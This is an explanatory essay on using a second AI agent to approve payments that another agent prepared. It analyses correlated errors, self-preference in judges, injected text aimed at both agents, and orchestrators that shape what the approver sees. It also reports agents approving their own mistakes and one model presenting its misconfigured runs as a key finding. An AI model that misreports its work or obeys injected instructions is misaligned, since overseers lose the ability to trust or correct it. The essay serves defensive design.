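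A model can approve its own error even when it has all the evidence needed to catch it. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked eleven models to convert short programs from an old version of Python to a new one. In a separate call, they gave each model the original and its converted program and asked whether the two behaved identically. In 262 cases the behaviour had changed in ways the researchers were looking for, and the model that made the change approved it in 83 of them (31.7 per cent). One model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, then concluded that the results would be the same. A shared session can't explain these failures, because the reviews took place in separate calls. Five models approved none of their own errors and one approved all of them, although they had the same kind of evidence, so the quality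 of the reviewer evidently matters a great deal.

An agent checking its own work may also choose evidence that would not expose a mistake. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes "confirmatory self-testing", in which an agent tests its work only on cases that its mistaken assumption already allows. An accounts agent that believes a supplier has changed banks might do the same by comparing the new account number with the email that announced it. The numbers would match even if the email were fraudulent. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built software in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, 52.7 per cent also passed hidden tests. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5 per cent.

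Better evidence reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent had passed a test it had chosen itself. When the agent had passed the relevant existing tests, 28 per cent of its patches were still wrong, compared with 40 per cent when it had passed other tests from the same project.

Instructions can improve the agent's use of evidence, but not reliably. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt requiring an agent to return to the original requirement and not take the expected answer from its own code. Similarly, an agent handling a payment would work out the amount from the purchase order before looking at the payment form. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), an instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis made one model 23.0 percentage points more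 accurate. With the same instruction, another model opened more of the contrary evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

Purchase orders and a second judge can each help prevent wrong payments, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent misreads 100 invoices, and purchase orders contradict 80 of the resulting payments. The other 20 have no purchase order. If the agent opens every order and stops at every mismatch, it prevents 80 wrong payments without a second judge, and 20 go out. If it explains away a quarter of the mismatches, perhaps by assuming that the supplier added a delivery, 40 go out. A second judge who doesn't share the misreading could stop the additional 20, and might catch some of the payments without a purchase order by reading the invoices independently.

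In version B, the purchase order may not help, because the amount is right and the order may not mention a bank account. The useful check is still to call the supplier on the number already on file. But injected text can supply a different phone number, and an agent that has already accepted the new bank details may accept that number too. A second party could make the call using the supplier's existing records, without opening the invoice.

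## Two copies of the same model

The simplest way to remove the bias that Khullar and colleagues found is to move the approval into a new session. A second copy of the model runs in its own session, so it reviews the $48,000 payment with no record of having prepared it. How much this helps depends on what causes the first copy's mistakes.

### What the second copy has of its own

The approving copy has its own conversation, so the wrong figure in the first copy's notes doesn't reach it unless someone passes the notes along. It can have its own instructions, for example to read the invoice before opening the payment form. It can also have its own credentials, so that the accounting system lets it approve payments but not prepare them. If the first copy's credentials let it prepare payments but not approve them, neither copy can perform the other's step. The rule assumes that the preparer and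 approver are distinct, and this arrangement comes much closer to meeting that assumption than one agent in one session did.

Both copies still share the same weights, and with them everything the model learned in training, including systematic errors. Suppose a German supplier writes $4,800 as 4.800,0, with a full stop for the thousands and a comma for the decimal. A model that tends to drop both marks will read 48000. That tendency is in the weights, not in the first copy's notes, so a fresh copy that opens the same invoice will probably make the same mistake.

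### Which sense of "the same AI" matters

Whether two copies of a model are one AI or two depends on what "the same AI" means. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of genetically identical aspens that share a root system, describes several units that could count as an individual, including a single conversation, a model with all of its conversations, and a family of models that a company keeps updating under one name. Counting employees doesn't require this choice, because each person has one body, with its own memory and motives.

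For independent judgment, what matters is whether the two roles share the thing that caused the mistake. If the first copy misread the invoice because of a misleading remark earlier in its session, a new conversation is enough to remove the cause. If the first copy wrote in a permanent notes file that the supplier had changed banks, and the second copy consults the same file, a new conversation doesn't help, and the designer has to separate the notes too. If the cause is a habit from training, the relevant unit is the model, and both copies have the habit. So once a designer has separated the conversations and any stored notes, having the same weights is the sense that matters most. (Other purposes need other ways of counting. An access log counts credentials, and a court may count differently again.)

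### How often both copies fail

Engineers faced a similar problem with programs written by people. To make critical software more reliable, they had several programmers or teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions and took a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a wrong majority would be very rare. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, explained why wrong majorities are usually more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard ones.

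Their argument also applies to copies of a model, with runs in place of programmers. Let t(x) be the chance that a run gets invoice x wrong, and let E be the average over all the invoices a company receives.

1. One run gets a randomly chosen invoice wrong with probability E[t].
2. Two runs on the same invoice have the same t(x), but chance plays out separately in each, so both get it wrong with probability t(x) × t(x), or t(x)².
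3. Averaged over all invoices, the probability that both runs fail is E[t²].
4. The variance of t, which measures how much the difficulty differs between invoices, is by definition E[t²] − (E[t])².

Rearranging the last line gives the result:

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Someone who assumed that the two runs fail independently would predict (E[t])². Var(t) is the excess over that prediction. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every invoice is equally hard.

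Suppose a run has a 0.02 chance of error on 90 per cent of invoices and a 0.82 chance on the other 10 per cent, perhaps because they use unfamiliar number formats. This is what happens, on average, to a thousand invoices:

| | Easy invoices | Hard invoices | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of error per run | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| First run wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
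| Both runs wrong | 0.36 | 67.24 | 67.6 |

The average error rate is 10 per cent, so if the two runs erred independently, both would fail on 1 per cent of invoices. They actually both fail on 6.76 per cent, which is that 1 per cent plus the variance of the error rate across invoices, 5.76 per cent. The second run misses 67.6 per cent of the first run's errors, although it misjudges only 10 per cent of invoices overall, because an invoice that the first run got wrong is more likely to be a hard one.

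Eckhardt and Lee count a case as a joint failure even if the two versions give different wrong answers, because they have in mind critical systems where nobody could step in to resolve the disagreement. An accounts department can hold a payment when two figures differ, so if the approving copy reads the amount for itself, the share of payments that are wrong and still go through may be lower than 6.76 per cent. But the second copy also makes errors, and in the example it stops about 32 correct payments in every thousand as well as at least 32 wrong ones.

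The result depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. If a newer model made no errors on the easy invoices and was no better on the hard ones, its error rate would fall from 10 to 8.2 per cent, but a second copy would miss 82 per cent of the errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. In the extreme case, a company turns off the randomness in how the model chooses its words and gives both copies identical text. Each t(x) is then close to 0 or 1, and the second copy misses almost everything the first one missed.

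Adding more copies doesn't solve this. If three copies read each invoice and the majority wins, the error rate in the example falls only from 10 to about 9.3 per cent. On the hard invoices it rises from 82 to 91 per cent, because the wrong copies usually outvote a correct one. Five copies do slightly worse than three, with an overall error rate of about 9.6 per cent.

### Whether copies repeat themselves

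The figures of 0.02 and 0.82 are invented, and real models might vary much more from one run to the next. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they vary when a question has many good answers. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Software then scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82.

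In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the high similarity between answers from the same model, but they doubt that it means much because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even among pairs they picked out for answering the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

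The two papers give a reason to doubt that randomness alone will make two copies of a model answer differently. If a model's runs produce similar answers when many answers would do, they may also produce similar answers when the most likely reading of an invoice is wrong. Neither paper studies mistakes, however. A request for a motto has no wrong answer, whereas all copies should read an invoice the same way, and a model that always read it correctly would give the same answer every time.

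More direct evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues' code conversions, which each model reviewed in a separate call. Some models approved none of their own errors, so a second run of these models can evidently detect mistakes made in the first.

### Whether a model favours its own work

Apart from any shared errors, a copy might also be lenient towards the first copy's work because of self-preference. This is the tendency of a judge, the researchers' term for a model that grades other models' output, to rate its own output more highly than it deserves.

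The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is worrying if a model is to approve its own output. But the preference could be for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a large preference of this kind, shared by the models it covered, and no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

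Other studies disagree about the extra preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human graders and with unrelated judges, and found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with its own or a related model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models, of which eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither measurably. The causes are also uncertain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions three possible causes, which are real differences in quality, the familiarity of a model's own text, and a preference for some style that shapes both the model's writing and its grading.

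Tasks with checkable answers are more relevant to a payment. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual test results. For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly passed programs that failed a test. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by its rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratios ran from 0.83 to about 20, and for eight of the twelve judges they were clearly above 1.

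GPT-5, which had the ratio of 20, was also the most accurate judge, at 97 per cent. A strong model's failures may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges had got them right. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the hardest group. The ratio for another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 6 to 1.1 in that group, which is consistent with no bias.

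This control has a gap, because a program can be easy for most judges and hard for the model that wrote it. If GPT-5 wrote a bug because it misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding would lead it to expect the program to pass. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured the chance that the judge would prefer its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge had been favouring itself, the chance should have fallen sharply.

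Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, on average about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference appeared to come from the judge's trouble with the question rather than from favouritism. On reading-comprehension questions, for instance, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3 per cent chance of beating a right one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The models were mostly older and smaller than those in Pombal and colleagues' study, and they compared two answers instead of passing or failing one. These results therefore don't rule out real favouritism by GPT-5.

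The distinction does little to reduce the risk for a company choosing an approver. A judge that can't recognise the right answer to a question it got wrong has the weakness that Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes, and it will pass a copy's mistake even without favouritism. Favouritism may be the smaller danger with invoices, because a payment form contains a name, an amount and an account number, which leaves little style for a model to detect or favour. An explanation written by the first copy contains much more, which is a good reason to keep it from the approver.

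### One document that deceives both copies

So far the hard invoices have been hard by accident. In version B of the payment, somebody can make one hard on purpose.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed mix, but an attacker looks for the invoice, letter or injected text with the highest t(x). If a piece of injected text deceives one run 90% of the time, it deceives two copies that read the same document about 81% of the time, assuming it works equally well on both roles. The company may have measured a much lower rate of joint failure on ordinary invoices, but it can't use that rate to estimate how often both copies would fail under attack.

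The attacker can also practise. If the company uses a commercial model, the attacker can usually rent the same one, write plausible instructions for an accounts agent and test hundreds of wordings in private. A thief can't rehearse this way on a human finance manager. The company's actual instructions to each copy may differ from the attacker's guess, and text that works on the preparing copy may fail on an approving copy with other instructions. These differences give some protection, but the attacker can put a separate message for each copy in the same document.

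A forgery can mislead both copies without containing hidden instructions. A letter with the supplier's logo, its correct reference number and a new bank account could deceive two copies or two people, even if they read it perfectly, when they have nothing else to go on. Crundwell's forged invoices deceived Dixon's auditors, who had neither her training nor her memories. The weakness here comes from both roles relying on the same piece of evidence, not from their shared weights, so replacing one copy with a different reader would not fix it.

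### Giving the second copy different evidence

A supporter of using two copies could accept all this and reply that the second copy need not read the same document. It could calculate the amount due from the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, without opening the invoice. Identical weights would then matter less, because the approving copy would not encounter whatever made the invoice hard to read.

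This is a strong reply, because a less accurate approver can catch many more of the preparer's errors if it doesn't tend to err on the same payments. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the preparing copy errs on 10 per cent of invoices, mostly the hard ones. The approving copy now works from the order and the delivery record and errs twice as often, on 20 per cent of payments, but is no more likely to err on the ones the preparer got wrong. Both copies then err on 2 per cent of payments, compared with 6.76 per cent when both read the invoice.

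To get this benefit, a company needs evidence from a separate source. A supplier's file doesn't count as a second source for the bank account if a clerk updated it from the forged letter, or if the preparing agent can edit it. The approver must also reach its own figure before it sees the proposed one, and a mismatch must stop the payment until someone resolves it. If the orchestrator can ask a third copy to read the invoice and break the tie, most of the hard invoices will be paid.

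The approver also needs the underlying records, not only the first copy's conclusions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another round of Epoch AI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer with only the write-up would have seen a surprising result but not the settings that could have revealed its cause.

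Giving the two copies different evidence won't correct a mistake in reasoning that they share. If the model wrongly believes that a certain kind of sale carries no tax, both copies will leave the tax out, even if they start from different documents. A tool such as tax software can help in some of these cases because its answer doesn't depend on what the model believes, but only if the approving copy uses it, enters the right kind of sale and accepts the result.

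Giving the copies different instructions is a weaker remedy on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most models would write. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Telling a copy to act as a suspicious auditor might likewise change how it words its verdict more than what it notices. A fresh session may not add much either, since Song found that a review in a fresh session scored hardly better than a single review in the original session.

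A company can measure how much its own arrangement helps before relying on it. It takes old invoices with known correct amounts, including many awkward ones, and runs the preparing copy on each several times, because a single run can't show whether t(x) is 0.02 or 0.82. It then gives the wrong payments to the approving copy and counts how many it passes. Human clerks' old mistakes can't replace these wrong payments in the test, because the clerks didn't share the model's weights.

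## An approving agent built on a different model

Two copies of a model tend to misread the same invoices because they have the same weights. A common remedy is to have another developer's model approve the invoices. COSO, an organisation whose internal-control framework many companies use, supports checking AI output with more than one model. The other developer chose its own training data and methods, so its model may correctly read 4.800,0 as 4,800 when the preparing model reads it as 48,000. The second model helps less if both models tend to misread the same invoices.

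### Two models in the formula

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both runs have the same chance of error on any particular invoice. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They wrote about programming teams told to work in different ways, for instance in different languages, but the same mathematics applies to two AI models.

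Let a(x) be the chance that the preparing model gets invoice x wrong, and b(x) the chance that the approving model does. Both get it wrong with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all invoices gives:

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

If the two models failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the product of the averages. The covariance is positive when invoices that are harder than usual for one model tend to be harder than usual for the other too. For two copies of one model, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

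In the earlier example, the preparing model misread 2 per cent of easy invoices and 82 per cent of hard ones. Suppose the approving model also errs on 10 per cent of invoices overall, but on 6.67 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Easy invoices | Hard invoices | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Preparing model's chance of error | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
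| Approving model's chance of error | 0.0667 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Preparing model wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 1.2 | 32.8 | 34 |

The two models now fail together on 3.4 per cent of invoices, about half the 6.76 per cent for two copies of the preparing model. This is still more than three times the 1 per cent expected if their failures were independent, and the covariance accounts for the other 2.4 percentage points. If any disagreement stops a payment, the new approver also delays more correct payments, 66 in every thousand compared with about 32 for a copy.

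On the same figures, two copies of the approving model would both fail on only 2 per cent of invoices, which is better than the mixed pair. The approving model's errors are spread more evenly across invoices, so an error in one run is weaker evidence that another run will fail on the same invoice. Someone who compared the mixed pair only with two copies of the preparing model would attribute all of the improvement to diversity, when much of it comes from choosing a model that handles hard invoices better.

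A different model can even make matters worse. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) warns that a very different but much less reliable partner may do more harm than a second version built the same way. Suppose the company picks a cheap approver that errs on 80 per cent of hard invoices and 30 per cent of easy ones. The covariance falls from 5.76 to 3.6 percentage points, so the two models' errors are less alike. But the product of the averages rises from 1 to 3.5 per cent, so both models now fail together on 7.1 per cent of invoices, up from 6.76 per cent.

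The joint failure rate would fall below the product of the two models' failure rates only if the covariance were negative, meaning that one model did well on the invoices the other got wrong. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

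### Programmers who never met

People with different backgrounds share failures too. The best-known evidence comes from a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Twenty-seven programs passed the 200 tests required to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran a million more tests on each.

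Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One shared mistake involved checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programs could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a gap in the programmers' knowledge of geometry rather than the wording of the specification. Programmers at different universities also made the same mistakes, so choosing programmers from different places would not have removed them.

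Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A second programmer may still help, though. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when three of the programs voted, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some trios were still worse than some single programs.

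In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times in a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

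Most of the failures came from one kind of mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. When the points are almost in line, the circle through them is enormous even though a small one would contain them. Programs from different agent systems often failed in exactly the same way. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures matched on every test in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65 per cent) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55 per cent).

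Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. An approver can similarly help a company whose preparing model is unusually poor at some kind of invoice, but it helps much less with a mistake that most models make.

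### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

If any mismatch stops a payment, a joint failure does harm only when both models read the same wrong amount. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

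When two models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give one third. On a leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choice.

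If 60 per cent applied to the mixed pair in the invoice example, about 20 of the 34 joint failures in every thousand invoices would be matching wrong amounts and go through. This is only a rough guide. An invoice permits far more wrong readings than a question with four options, so the two models should match by chance less often. But a model that misreads 4.800,0 will nearly always read 48000, so there may be few likely wrong answers.

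Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed. Examiners usually include a wrong option that looks right, and people who make mistakes tend to choose it too. The 60 per cent therefore reflects the questions as well as whatever the models have in common.

Models from the same company agreed more, but the size of the effect depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added 5.5. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and the same rise in accuracy added about 1.4. On both, more accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. This makes it harder to choose an approver, because a company will want both models to be accurate. Perhaps accurate models make few mistakes of their own, so most of their remaining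 errors are ones that nearly every model makes.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Companies sometimes build their products on another developer's model, so a buyer should ask which model a product uses.

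### What nine opinions are worth

Some systems ask several models to vote so that their mistakes might cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read pairs of sentences and decided, for example, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

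The calculation uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose there are k judges whose errors all have variance s², and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The variance of the judges' average error is then:

s² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent judges it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

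n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding judges would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. A preparer and one approver with this correlation would be equivalent to 1.44 independent votes.

On two other sets of sentences, the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes. When all nine agreed on an item in the main set, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about one such item in 5,000. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

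Human labels were much less correlated. For the same three sets of sentences, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The model panel had nine members, but the difference in size hardly matters, since ten judges as correlated as the models would be equivalent to only 2.21 votes. A more serious limitation is that Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from a hundred. The estimate therefore describes strangers from a large pool, and two accountants who trained in the same department may have much more in common.

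Using judges from different companies did little to help. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs had judges from different companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the same question by counting the false claims that both models accepted, which matters more to an approver. They tested 15 models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. As well as using the models' written answers, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true.

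With one type of probe, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. (The correlation between the preparer and the invented approver in the invoice example is 0.27, about the same as for models in different families.) But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 within them. With the other type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4.

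Littlewood and Miller's formula explains why lower correlation reduced joint errors so little. About half of the joint errors came from the product of the two error rates, which changing the model family does not reduce. Figures for individual pairs also ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a company would learn far more by testing particular models than by checking who made them.

### Evidence for mixing models

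Some newer results are more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether an agent's work met each requirement on a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made errors that overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. These models are newer than Kohli's judges, and checking work against requirements is closer to an approver's job than comparing sentences.

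However, low overlap in errors may exaggerate the benefit of using a different model. The three models differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. A strict model errs mainly by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so those errors can't coincide. For a payment, only wrong acceptances count toward the joint failure rate. The strict model may still be the better approver, though it would cause more delays. But the company could have gotten some of that benefit by telling either model to be stricter.

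In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) directly compared mixed-model and same-model reviews. The study reused 30 programs, documents and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 from Song's earlier work, with 150 planted errors in total. Over 900 review sessions, Song tested ten arrangements, with Opus itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers.

Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. The difference of 14 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

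But GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. In the 29 items for which Song had complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4 per cent of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a more capable one. Similarly, in the invoice example, two copies of the approving model did better than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, scored no better than Opus did when Opus reviewed its own work.

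Song also reports problems with the records. Song left out 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 in which Opus had reviewed its own work in the original session, because most of the findings in that run appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. This leaves 856 sessions. The excluded run did not contribute to the headline figures of 56.7 and 42.7 per cent, but Song has no raw model output for the other Opus reviews either and calls them unverified. The headline figures come from one run of each arrangement, and each is the highest in its range. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs scored 44.7 to 56.7 per cent and Opus alone scored 30.0 to 42.7 per cent, so the mixed pair scored higher in every combination.

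Opus scored higher on programs, but every model from another company scored higher than Opus on documents. The outside models also raised false alarms, about 9 per cent of which seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In most of those, the model wrongly said that a feature or tool did not exist. An approving agent might similarly reject a payment for software that came out after its training ended.

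### From test questions to payments

None of these experiments involved an agent approving a payment, and they differ from one in ways that pull in opposite directions.

The classification results probably look worse than results on payments would, because Kohli's sentence pairs often divided human readers, whereas an invoice usually has one correct total. Some of the judges' "errors" were therefore defensible minority opinions. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli also cautions that the correlation may be different in tasks such as code review, where the judge does more than pick a label.

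Error rates differ as well. Kohli's judges were wrong on roughly a third of the main set, and a company would not let an agent prepare payments if it were wrong that often. When errors are rare and two models make them equally often, the correlation between their errors is nearly the same as the share of the preparer's errors that the approver misses. Suppose each model misreads 1 per cent of invoices. With the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between families, the approver would miss about 27 per cent of the preparer's errors, and with Kohli's 0.39 about 40 per cent. Either is a great improvement on having no approver, but independence would imply only 1 per cent. (This assumes that the correlation stays the same as models improve, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it may rise.)

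Song's experiment has a different weakness as evidence about version A of the payment, the misplaced decimal point, because Opus planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions. They were therefore not mistakes it was prone to make. A model reviewing its own natural mistakes may do worse than Opus did here, so a different model's advantage could be larger than 14 points.

Version B looks more like a planted error, because someone has changed the bank details deliberately, but Song's errors were not designed to deceive anybody. Using a different model for approval offers some protection. If injected text works on the preparing model 90 per cent of the time and on the approving model 30 per cent of the time, it gets past both about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two copies of the preparing model. But an attacker who can practise on one model can practise on both,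 and a convincing forged letter may still get past both.

For these reasons, a company shouldn't use another brand of model in place of evidence from a separate source. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining human review and rule-based checks with models whose training differs meaningfully.

A company that still wants a different model can test each candidate on old invoices the same way it would test a second copy, and include a fresh copy of the preparing model for comparison. It should also count the correct payments each candidate rejects, and try the best candidate in both roles.

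Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that works even when nobody knows the right answers. The company asks both models separately whether an invoice is for more than $10,000, and then whether it is for $10,000 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, and the company can count such cases without checking the invoices. The count is only a minimum, because a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If both models read $4,800 as $48,000, for example, they would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the test would miss the error.

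## Separate agent identities under one controller

A company can use two different models for the $48,000 payment and still leave every decision about them to one piece of software, the orchestrator. The orchestrator first starts the preparing agent, whose account can create payments but not release them. It then starts the approving agent, whose account can release payments but not create them. The agents have different names and credentials, but the orchestrator wrote the instructions for both.

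### What the orchestrator decides

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tests systems in which an orchestrator controls the work without doing any of it. The orchestrator selects the other agents and decides what each one works on, who verifies the result, whether to adopt it and who carries it out, but it can't inspect or change the files. An orchestrator could likewise control payments without having permission to create or release one, and someone who checked its permissions would find little to worry about.

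The orchestrator could still determine whether a payment is approved. It might instruct the approver to accept any payment whose form is complete, or show the approver the form and the preparing agent's summary but not the invoice. If the approver refuses, the orchestrator decides whether to ask again, and whom to ask. It could do all this without bad intent, since sending a summary takes fewer resources than sending the whole file, and a target of clearing every invoice by Friday gives it a reason to try again.

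In version A of the payment, the summary leads the approver to expect the wrong amount. In version B, the approver receives the attacker's claim about a new bank account as a colleague's finding. Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, warns in its article *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) that an agent has no reason to question what a peer passes on. It adds that when agents share a memory, the others all treat one agent's wrong account number as fact.

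An access review would probably miss a shared controller, because the reviewer looks for any single identity that holds conflicting permissions. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities describes a pattern that would easily pass such a review. Several agents serve a common goal, usually with the same code and runtime environment, and one blueprint produces a separate identity for each role. Microsoft considers a single blueprint appropriate because the agents share one trust boundary. That is sensible for cooperating agents, but a reviewer who sees only the list of identities can't tell them from agents that are supposed to check each other.

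Kovrr gives an example in which one agent may draft a payment instruction, another may validate its format, and a third may submit validated instructions. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the agents make payments, a power nobody granted them.

### The smallest group that can send the payment

AuthorityLens, a method Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from outcomes, such as a certain account receiving the money, instead of permissions. A group of parties is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring it about without anyone else. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. The size of the smallest minimal group is the fewest parties that must act together to bring the outcome about.

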